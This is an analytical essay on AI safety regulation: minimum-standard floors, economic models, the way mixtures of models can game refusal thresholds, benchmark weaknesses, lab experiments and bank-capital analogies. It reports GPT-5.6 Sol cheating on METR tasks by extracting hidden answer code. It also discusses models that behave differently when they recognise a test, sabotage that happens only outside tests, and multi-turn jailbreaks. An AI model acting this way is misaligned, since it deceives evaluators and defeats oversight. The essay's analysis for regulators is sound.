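*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one general-purpose developer and several specialists who compete for customers. In its example, the specialists are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the developer, loses reputation or pays a penalty. The developer still has a reason to make the model safe, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one.

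The developer invests in safety first. Each specialist then bargains with the developer over the fee for access, decides whether to do more safety training on its own data, and chooses how much to sell. More training makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. Each specialist therefore aims for the level of total safety at which another batch of data would cost as much as the accidents it prevented. The specialist supplies whatever part of that total the developer has not.

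A floor on the specialists changes nothing if it is below this target. If it is above the target, the specialists meet it, and the developer invests at least as much as it would without the rule. When a floor on the developer makes it do more, the specialists do less, but never by enough to lower total safety.

In this model, an overly strict floor could also push firms towards less safe products that the rule doesn't reach. Suppose the chatbot saves an agency $100,000 a year before any spending on safety, and a strict floor makes the agency spend $110,000 on safety. The agency will go back to answering customers without the chatbot. If enough agencies do so, or if the developer's own floor is too expensive, the developer may leave the market. Specialists could then turn to an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Tsoy calculates that total investment in safety is generally lower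 with such a model, because no developer is paying for safety work that benefits everyone.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. But competition isn't necessary to eliminate backfiring in the game of Laufer and colleagues. Moving the negotiation over payment is enough, even with a single specialist and the same costs.

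Suppose the two firms negotiate a fixed fee *after* the developer has invested, and share the gains from the deal equally. Without a floor, the developer again brings the product to 0.25. The specialist now keeps all the revenue from anything it adds, so it adds 0.5 and the product reaches 0.75. Then the regulator puts a floor of 0.6 on the specialist. If the developer did nothing, the specialist would have to spend 0.36 to earn 0.6, leaving 0.24 for the firms to share and a fee of 0.12 for the developer. If the developer invests as before, its fee is 0.25 and it keeps 0.1875 after costs, so it carries on investing. Under a floor of 0.9, it would increase its contribution to 0.3. The developer now gets a lower fee if it leaves work undone, and a floor can only raise the specialist's cost of doing that work.

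The specialists also behave differently in the two models. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so if the developer does less, the final product is less safe unless a floor prevents it. Tsoy's specialists make up any shortfall from their target with or without a rule, so a floor below that target gives the developer no assurance it didn't already have. This difference is enough to prevent a floor from backfiring whenever the specialists do some of the safety work themselves, even if the firms fix the payment in advance. It arises because each further step in Laufer and colleagues' game brings the same revenue but costs more, while each step in Tsoy's model costs the same but brings less benefit.

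Which economic model fits better probably varies by contract. A developer that sells access by the token (a fragment of text) can set its price after it has trained the AI model, which resembles Tsoy's order of events. A deal to share revenue from products built on AI models that don't exist yet is closer to the other economic model. Tsoy's result also requires the specialist to know how safe the base model is when it negotiates. If evaluations can't distinguish a safe base model from a dangerous one, the fee can't reflect the difference, and the developer loses its reward for being careful. The errors that cause false passes would therefore weaken this incentive too.

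A floor on the developer never backfires in one model and doesn't reduce total safety in the other. In Tsoy's model, a moderate floor can also raise the industry's combined profit. The developer's safety work helps every specialist, but the developer captures only part of the gain, so it may do too little even from the industry's point of view. Shifting existing liability from the specialists to the developer wouldn't help, because the developer would raise its fee to cover the cost, leaving everyone's investment unchanged.

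Neither model includes a primary test, so neither can show whether a developer would evaluate its systems less carefully because a floor backed up the test. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors that more training data gradually reduces. Both models assume perfect enforcement. In the first, a firm either meets the floor or leaves the market, and in the second, the regulator has reliable audits and large enough fines.

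### Getting round a floor with mixtures

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, drop the assumption of perfect enforcement. In their model, the regulator can question a system and record the results but can't look inside it. The firm knows its system better than the regulator does, and any finite set of test results depends partly on luck.

The regulator can't be sure which firms comply, so it tries to make them sort themselves. A firm pays an entry fee for a licence that lets it earn an amount that depends on its test results, up to a cap. The regulator designs the licences so that a firm with a failing system can't expect to earn back the fee and stays out, while a firm with a passing system expects a profit and enters. Singh and colleagues call it a perfect market outcome when every failing firm stays out and every passing firm enters.

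They prove that a regulator can achieve this only with requirements under which every mixture of failing systems also fails. A mixture here is a service that sends each request at random to one of several models. In mathematical terms, the set of failing patterns of evidence must be closed and convex.

The reason is that expected earnings average out. Suppose the entry fee is 15, and neither of two failing models has expected earnings above 15 under any licence. A service that uses each of them half the time can't have expected earnings above 15 either. If the requirement counts that service as passing, the regulator has to offer a licence that raises the service's expected earnings above 15. But that licence would also raise the expected earnings of at least one of the failing models above 15, so its developer would enter too.

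A single minimum on an average score passes this check, because a mixture of two systems that score below the minimum also scores below it. A rule that combines two minimums usually fails the check. Suppose a regulator requires a chatbot to score above 0.7 on refusing requests about explosives and above 0.7 on refusing requests about poisons. The scores below are invented.

| System | Explosives | Poisons | Result |
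| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | Fails |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.9 | Fails |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | Passes |

The firm has improved neither model, yet its service now meets both requirements. The service refuses three-quarters of the requests in each category, just as a single model with scores of 0.75 would, but it gives less protection against an attacker who repeats requests. Suppose each model always gives the same response to the same request. A single model with a score of 0.75 will answer a quarter of the poison requests, however often an attacker repeats them. With the mixture, an attacker who repeats a request will soon reach both models. Model A answers 40% of the poison requests and model B 10%, so between 40% and 50% of them will eventually succeed.

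This is gaming, and it requires no forged results or special training on the test. Many services already route requests among several models for ordinary commercial reasons.

Singh and colleagues propose that the regulator extend the failing set to include every mixture of failing systems. This closes the loophole but can create false fails. In the example, a model scoring 1.0 and 0.7 just fails, and so does one scoring 0.7 and 1.0. An even mixture of them scores 0.85 on both tests, so it has to fail too. If every pair of scores is possible, a system now passes only when its two scores average more than 0.85. An honest firm's single model that scores 0.8 on both tests now fails, although it comfortably met the original requirement.

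Alternatively, the regulator could replace the two minimums with one on the average of the scores. A requirement to average more than 0.75 would stop model A, model B and the mixture, and would admit the honest firm. But it would also admit a model that scores 1.0 on explosives and 0.55 on poisons. Rules about a system's accuracy on its worst-served group of users have the same defect as the two minimums, and Singh and colleagues propose replacing them with a weighted average over the groups.

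A backstop is meant to make sure that a system has no dangerous weakness, which suggests a separate minimum for each danger. But a regulator can't enforce those minimums exactly from test results alone, and the average it can enforce may hide a weakness.

The proof covers only regulators who see nothing but results. An inspector who could find the router, the component that assigns requests to models, could require A and B to pass separately. That access would strengthen such a floor more than adding test questions would. But Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often don't get it.

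Singh and colleagues tested their ideas in simulations. In one, the regulator had banned three patterns of results, and a firm produced a fourth by choosing among the three at random. A regulator who compared the new pattern with each banned one separately granted the licence, but one who had also banned all mixtures of the three refused it. Another simulation used two programs that classify pictures of birds. One relied heavily on the background, such as water behind a waterbird, which the regulator wanted to discourage. With an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the better program's licence grew to the cap, and the other program never earned back its fee. These results confirm that the mathematics works in small cases, but they don't show how a company would respond to such a scheme.

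The scheme also relies on firms knowing whether their own systems comply. A firm that knows it would fail has a reason to stay out, but one that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee and enter. It may lose money if the regulator's test reveals the problem. If the developer and the regulator overlook the same danger, the licence will not keep the model off the market. Such licences therefore work best against firms that hide known problems, but a backstop also has to deal with honest mistakes.

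### Stopping at the minimum

Firms that honestly comply with a floor may still do no more than it requires. Economists call it *bunching* when many firms end up exactly at a threshold because going further would cost more than it earns. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, both firms do exactly what floors of 0.5 and 1 require.

When firms bunch at the floor, none has a safety margin if the regulator has set the floor too low. Suppose the regulator sets it at 1, and it later turns out that 1.2 was necessary. Every system on the market will then fall short by 0.2. In an unregulated market, some firms would probably have been above 1.2 and others far below it.

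Bunching at the floor can also lower the safety of firms that were above it. Consider five developers whose systems have safety levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, an average of 0.6. A floor of 0.5 lifts the lowest two, and if the others don't change, the average rises to 0.68. But suppose buyers can't judge safety and now treat official approval as sufficient. The three safer developers then no longer gain customers by exceeding the floor. If they all drop to it, the average falls to 0.5, lower than before the rule. The worst system has still improved from 0.2 to 0.5, which may be what matters most for a backstop, but the three safer systems have become less safe. Experiments are needed to show whether people actually drop to an imposed minimum.

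*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein et al., 2024) proposes keeping the minimum and rewarding developers for exceeding it. It treats approval as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or loses. The bid is the safety of the submitted model, and a developer can't recover what it spent on that safety. The regulator rejects models below the minimum, compares the rest in random pairs, and rewards the developer of the safer model in each pair. Bornstein and colleagues show that a rational developer will then submit a model above the minimum. In their numerical experiments, the auction raised safety by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a plain minimum.

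An invented example shows why developers don't stay at the floor. Two identical developers face a minimum safety level of 0.5. Each extra 0.1 of safety costs $1 million, and the safer developer wins a premium worth $3 million. If both stop at 0.5, each has an even chance of the premium, for an expected $1.5 million. But either could win the whole $3 million by being very slightly safer, so stopping at 0.5 isn't stable, and neither is any other fixed level. In equilibrium, each developer picks its extra spending at random between zero and $3 million, and the average safety level is 0.65.

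Someone has to fund the premium, and an auction suits only floors where levels of compliance can be ranked. It is hard to hold one over a duty that a firm has either met or not met, such as having a way to shut a system down.

The auction also makes it more important that the test measures safety accurately. Under a plain minimum, a developer that games the test has no reason to continue once it has passed, but in the auction every further increase in its score improves its chance of winning. Suppose the developers in the example could raise their scores by 0.1 for $500,000, half the price of a real improvement, by training on questions that resemble the regulator's. Each would spend its whole budget on the cheaper method. Scores would rise further than before, but the systems would be no safer than at the start.

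## Controlled experiments: failing tests and imposed minimums

The economic models take a test's error rates as given and assume that firms respond to a minimum standard only because it affects their profits. Experiments can help assess both assumptions. No published experiment appears to have subjected AI developers to a fallible primary test backed by a minimum standard, so the evidence comes from studies of how AI tests fail and from laboratory games in which ordinary people face an imposed minimum.

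### A trial of help with laboratory biology

Leading models now outscore experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether such models also help novices in a real laboratory.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 were allowed to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 were allowed to use only the internet. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

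The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher success rate.

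Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The group with AI access had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

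Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of success at such a task. The interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2, so the regulator couldn't tell from this trial whether the models are dangerous. A larger trial could narrow the interval. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% in the main measure would require about 300 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Each person would need eight weeks in an equipped laboratory.

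Results from trials this long also go out of date quickly. This one used models from mid-2025, and developers were already selling newer ones when the results appeared in February 2026. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests), so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what a public product would have allowed. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models. They often failed to get correct DNA sequences from them and rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got more out of the same models.

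A developer using this trial would have to decide whether to release based on an estimate that ranges from harmless to seriously harmful. The break-even condition favours a cheap safeguard in this situation.

### One model with three scores

In the biology trial, more participants would have given a clearer answer. Other test results are unclear because evaluators can score the same data in several defensible ways. METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time.

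GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
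| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out all cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

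If a rule required stricter safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would escape them under METR's standard method and need them under either alternative. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied for this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right. However, an outside evaluation is supposed to provide evidence that doesn't come from the developer, and here the developer supplied part of what the conclusion rested on. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

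### What safety benchmarks measure

The biology trial and METR's evaluation took far more effort than the average safety test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 170 (81%) test only for dangers their designers already knew about, such as toxic language or fixed tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Only two test for wholly unforeseen behaviour. 166 benchmarks (79%) measure safety only as a pass/fail rate. Just 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their cutoffs.

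A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. The review illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of its requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.9% concerned sexual content. Multiplying each topic's share of queries by the share of requests the model doesn't refuse gives about one unrefused query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The review's table gives a lower rate for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) The model would meet a minimum of 80% refusals on both topics, although unrefused queries are about 800 times as common for sexual content as for self-harm.

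For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build these benchmarks, some of whom had doubts about them. Those who worked in industry said their safety evaluations did not use published benchmarks but relied on internal methods such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback. One interviewee feared that benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety. Another had built a benchmark on mental health and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

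Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the participants worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, not weapons. But if a regulator bases a measured minimum on a published benchmark, the developers who must meet that minimum may not trust the benchmark for their own decisions.

### Four kinds of error

A floor can do more about some of these errors than about others.

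| Source of error | What goes wrong | Does a measured minimum help? | Does a required safeguard help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Chance moves the result up or down | Yes, if it adds enough new data | Yes, but better data may be cheaper |
| Weak measurement | The test measures something other than the danger | Only if it measures the danger in a different way | Yes, if it works on dangers that nobody has identified |
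| Developer gaming | The developer improves the result and not the system | Rarely, since the developer can game it too | Yes, if an inspector can check it |
| Test-dependent behaviour | The system behaves differently in tests and in use | Only if the system can't recognise the test | Yes, if it doesn't rely on the system's own behaviour |

Random sampling makes test results noisy. Suppose a chatbot must refuse at least 95 of 100 requests for help with explosives, which the regulator draws at random from a very large pool. A chatbot that would refuse 93% of the pool has a 29% chance of passing, and one that would refuse 97% has an 8% chance of failing. If the regulator instead draws 1,000 requests and requires 950 refusals, the weaker chatbot's chance of passing falls below 1%.

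Asking a chatbot more questions takes few resources, so it is usually a better remedy for noise than putting a safeguard on every system. More data is harder to get in a laboratory trial, where each data point is a person who spends weeks at the bench. The regulator should also limit retakes, because the weaker chatbot has a 64% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, each on a fresh set of 100 questions.

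**Weak measurement.** More data doesn't help if the test asks the wrong questions. A virology quiz with 10,000 questions still doesn't measure practical laboratory skill. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article that draws together earlier research, describes how a system may pass tests of one request and one answer but fail when an attacker spreads a harmful request over many innocent-looking steps in a long conversation. A measured minimum based on single requests would also miss this failure, so its errors would not be independent of the primary test's. A minimum based on long conversations could catch it.

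GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is another example. It meant the score no longer measured the model's ability to do the work, though there is no sign that OpenAI arranged the cheating to influence the score.

A required safeguard can limit harm that no test anticipated. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend one for AI agents, systems that take actions such as changing files or making payments. The model can propose actions, but a separate program allows or blocks them, and high-risk actions need independent verification. The safeguard works the same way whether an attacker, a bug or a misunderstanding produced the proposal. If someone misclassifies a high-risk action as low-risk, however, the safeguard would let it through.

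**Developer gaming.** Developers of other products have long gamed tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists several cases. Some smartphones contain software that boosts performance while a common benchmark is running. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a software update, with a delay of several months that made detection less likely. A regulator that checked a measured minimum only once, before release, would have missed the change in the printers.

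An AI developer can raise a benchmark score without meaning to. Li and colleagues note that once a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in the training data for new models. A secret set of questions avoids this as long as it stays secret.

A developer could also game a required safeguard, for example by encrypting its model weights and then giving the key to hundreds of employees who don't need it. But an inspector who is allowed to look can count how many people have the key, and the developer can't fix the problem by training the model on the inspector's questions.

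Kovařík and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars switched to a low-emission mode during official checks. They use an invented case to show how much evidence good results would normally provide. An evaluator thinks a coding system is equally likely to be sound or to sabotage 1% of its tasks at random. If the system passes 1,000 tests without sabotage, the odds that it sabotages tasks fall below 1 in 20,000.

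That conclusion holds only if the system behaves the same in tests and in use. A system that committed sabotage only outside tests would pass all 1,000 as easily as a sound one, so the odds would stay even. Adding a measured minimum with another 1,000 questions of the same sort would not change them. Secure storage of the weights and a separate program that checks the agent's actions would still work. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not be a reliable backstop, because the refusals might also change outside tests.

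### When someone imposes a minimum

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether imposing a minimum leads people who would have exceeded it to do less. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired subjects anonymously as a "principal" and an "agent". The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent could transfer any number to the principal, who received double. A purely selfish agent would transfer nothing, while a transfer of 40 would leave both with 80 points.

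Before the transfer, the principal could leave the agent free or impose a minimum. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. Each agent stated in advance what they would transfer in each case.

| Minimum available to the principal | Average transfer if left free | Average transfer under the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
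| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 halved the average transfer, and a minimum of 20 raised it by almost half. A minimum forced the least generous agents to give more, but it also led many of the others to give less than they would have given freely, which Kosfeld and Falk call the hidden cost of control. When the minimum was low, the selfish agents gave only a little more, too little to make up for this reduction. When asked about their feelings, most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

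When the minimum was 5, the average was still more than twice that, so agents did not bunch at the minimum. A weak minimum also backfired in Laufer and colleagues' game and a strong one did not, but the cause there was profit rather than hurt feelings.

Under a minimum of 5, nobody can transfer less. If a little protection prevents most of the harm, such a minimum can be a worthwhile backstop even though it lowers the average transfer.

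Who imposes the minimum also seems to matter. In another version of the experiment, the rules fixed the minimum at 10 and the principal had no say. Agents in that version transferred more than agents whose principal had chosen to impose the same minimum. A law that applies to every AI developer is closer to the fixed rule, while a regulator who singled out one company for a special minimum would be closer to the distrustful principal.

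The size of the hidden cost is in doubt. In the original data, agents who were left free transferred between 17.4 and 25.1 on average, depending on the version. That gap is wider than the 5.5 points by which the minimum of 10 reduced transfers. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 three times, with 364 subjects in all. They reported that their results largely conflicted with the original ones and that the hidden costs were mostly small.

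Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) added a fourth repetition, which brought the number of subjects to 476, and found more support for the original result. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found that these were usually too small to undermine the minimum significantly. The repetitions tested the same low minimums that had backfired in the original experiment. A regulator should therefore treat the reaction as a serious possibility, but has little reason to expect that a modest minimum will halve anybody's effort.

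### A race between two companies

Real developers also face competitors, which the transfer experiment doesn't include. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online participants played rival companies. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points whatever the rival did: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

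The race stopped at a random moment after at least five rounds, and the player in front won 100 points. Tied players shared the prize. Choosing Unsafe development risked a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After these predictions failed, the researchers devised an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, which produced the result in the paper's title.

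In this analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80–90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

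The rules of the game may explain much of what lagging players did. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) makes clear in restating the rules that only the winner, or both players in a tie, can suffer the setback. A player too far behind to catch up can therefore choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the higher payment without risk. But a real company in last place could still have to pay for an accident caused by its model. The game also doesn't include harm to outsiders.

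If lagging firms did behave like lagging players, a minimum standard would mostly constrain them. The leader would already be doing much of what the standard required, and might welcome a rule that slowed the lagging firms. A regulator who looked only at the leading companies would conclude that the standard changed nothing. The regulator would also need to set the coverage threshold low enough to include the lagging firms.

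A floor might also help indirectly. If developers copy each other's unsafe choices, a rule that keeps one of them from making such a choice also gives the others less reason to make it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because no version of the game included a floor, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates show associations, not the effect of one player's move on the next.

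However, winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers did over the whole race, presumably because Unsafe development is faster. A floor that applied from the first round would have restrained many of the eventual winners, not only the players who had fallen behind. A regulator who arrives late may therefore find a leader who now behaves carefully but got ahead by choosing Unsafe earlier.

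### From laboratory subjects to firms

The subjects in these experiments were in a very different position from an AI company. The replications of the transfer experiment used students. The race experiment used volunteers from an online platform, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland, who played nine rounds on average. Each subject decided alone, within minutes, about small sums of the experimenters' money. A developer's decisions take months and involve managers, engineers and lawyers who may disagree, and a safety measure can cost millions.

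The agent's position also differs from a developer's. The agent's transfer goes to the person who imposed the minimum, so an agent who feels insulted can immediately punish that person and save money by giving less. A developer that cut its safety work to spite a regulator would mainly endanger its customers and the public. It might also lose business, and the regulator could set a stricter minimum the following year. These differences suggest that resentment matters less for firms, though it might still influence the engineers who do the work if they come to treat safety as a list of boxes to tick.

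The race is closer in subject to the AI industry, but Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real races involve many competitors, regulation and concern for reputation. Their players also saw their rival's progress, choices and accumulated risk after every round. A developer often doesn't know how carefully its competitors test their models, so it may react to a rumour of carelessness or fail to notice actual carelessness.

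Researchers can't easily close this gap by having language models play the companies. Pham and colleagues tested seven models in the same race. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Presenting the same game in a different form could also change the models' choices.

An experiment closer to the policy question would give players a test that sometimes passes dangerous products, let them pay to make it more accurate, and impose a minimum standard on half of them. The transfer game and the race include no such test, so, like the economic models, they can't show whether people check their products less carefully when they know there is a minimum standard as a backstop.

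## Floors in banking and taxation

Banking and corporate taxation both combine a measure that firms can manipulate with a minimum based on a cruder one. Large banks may use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need, but their capital can't fall below a minimum that doesn't depend on those models. Companies in Pakistan owe a tax on profits or a tax on sales, whichever is larger. Firms have been subject to such rules for years and file detailed returns with central banks and tax offices, so economists can study real firms with real money at stake, which was not possible in the laboratory experiments.

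### Two capital rules for banks

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in or left in. If a bank has assets worth 1,000 and owes 950 to depositors and other lenders, its capital is 50, and it can lose up to 50 and still repay them all. Owners tend to want less capital than is best for society, because deposit insurance and government rescues pass part of a failed bank's losses to other people. Regulators therefore require a minimum level of capital.

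Under the international Basel agreements, a bank's main capital requirement depends on risk. The bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results, and its capital must equal at least a set percentage of the total. Basel I, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed weights between 0% and 100%. A bank could therefore replace a safe loan with a riskier one from the same group and earn more interest without needing more capital. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models, with a supervisor's approval. The key estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A formula turns this probability into a risk weight, so a bank that reports a lower probability needs less capital.

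Basel III, the response to the 2008 financial crisis, added the *leverage ratio*. This is a bank's Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' funds) divided by its total exposure, which includes all its assets and some commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. The ratio doesn't use risk weights, and its minimum is 3%. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) reports that before the crisis, the largest European banks typically had leverage of about 33 times their common equity. Many highly indebted banks had nevertheless looked strong on the risk-based measure.

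The two rules bind different banks. Each hypothetical bank below has assets of 1,000. The risk-based rule requires capital of 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, the Basel III figure including a standard buffer. Company loans are weighted at 100% unless a bank's own models reduce the weight, and government bonds are weighted at zero.

| Bank | Risk-weighted assets | Risk-based requirement | Leverage floor | Capital required |
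| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender: 800 in company loans, 200 in bonds | 800 | 68 | 30 | 68 |
| Lender whose models cut the loans' weight to 85% | 680 | 57.8 | 30 | 57.8 |
| Lender whose models cut the loans' weight to 40% | 320 | 27.2 | 30 | 30 |
| Bond holder: 300 in company loans, 700 in bonds | 300 | 25.5 | 30 | 30 |

The leverage ratio is the stricter rule whenever risk-weighted assets are less than about 35% of total assets (3/8.5). Suppose the lender's loans deserve a risk weight of 100%. If its models understate the risk moderately, it holds 10.2 too little capital, and the floor does not require it to hold more. If they understate the risk enormously, the shortfall is 40.8, and the floor makes up only 2.8 of it. The floor also requires the bond holder to hold an extra 4.5 in capital, although it has reported its risks honestly.

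On this arithmetic, the floor does little about banks that misreport and imposes a cost on some banks that report accurately. The case for the floor is stronger if it also changes what banks choose to report.

### How a floor can make honesty pay

*Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) argues that a minimum capital requirement that doesn't depend on reported risk may be necessary to get banks to report their risk truthfully. In the paper's model, the capital requirement otherwise depends on the risk that the bank itself reports, and the supervisor has only a limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks.

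Invented figures show how this could work. For every 100 of assets, a safe bank needs capital of 1 and a risky bank needs 8. Each unit of capital costs the owners 0.1 a year more than borrowed money. A risky bank that claims to be safe holds 7 less capital and saves 0.7. The supervisor catches one liar in five and can take at most the bank's capital of 1. The expected penalty is only 0.2, so the bank lies.

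With a floor of 3, the same lie saves the bank only 5 units of capital, or 0.5 a year. The supervisor can now take 3 from a bank that it catches, so the expected penalty is 0.6, which is more than the lie saves. The risky bank therefore reports its true risk and raises its capital to 8, but the safe bank must hold 2 more than it needs.

Limited liability is also part of Blum's explanation of the incentive to understate risk. The owners of a bank with very little capital keep the profits if a gamble succeeds and lose almost nothing of their own if it fails. When a floor makes them put in more of their own money, they bear more of the losses and have less reason to understate the bank's risk.

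In the invented example, the floor is 3 and the risky bank ends up with capital of 8. The floor still constrains the bank, because without it the bank would go back to lying and cut its capital to 1. A supervisor looking at the bank's accounts might miss this because its capital is far above the floor.

### What German banks reported

Banks have understated their risk. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the introduction of Basel II in Germany using the central bank's register of loans. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied to use their own models. These were the largest banks, and they made about half of the loans.

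Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. During the changeover, these banks estimated default probabilities for loans in both approved and unapproved portfolios, but the estimates affected capital requirements only in the approved ones. A company that borrowed from two banks might have one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in an unapproved one. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have agreed on average.

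For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower than those that did not. A difference of this size reduces the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5–17.5%. Averages across all of the 45 banks' loans between 2008 and 2012 show the same pattern.

| | Loans whose estimates affected capital | Loans whose estimates did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
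| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that the capital required for the loans under the model-based rule would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if actual default rates had replaced the banks' estimates.

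The estimates were also lower where banks had more to gain from a low estimate. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower default probabilities than other banks did for the same company in the same year. Understatement was greatest for companies with low default probabilities, where a small change in the estimate reduces required capital the most under the formula.

Behn and colleagues found that the problem was mainly in new loans. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, which suggests that bankers did not simply lower the figures once a model was approved. Estimates fell short of actual defaults by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation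 that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They stress that their findings are not about outright fraud.

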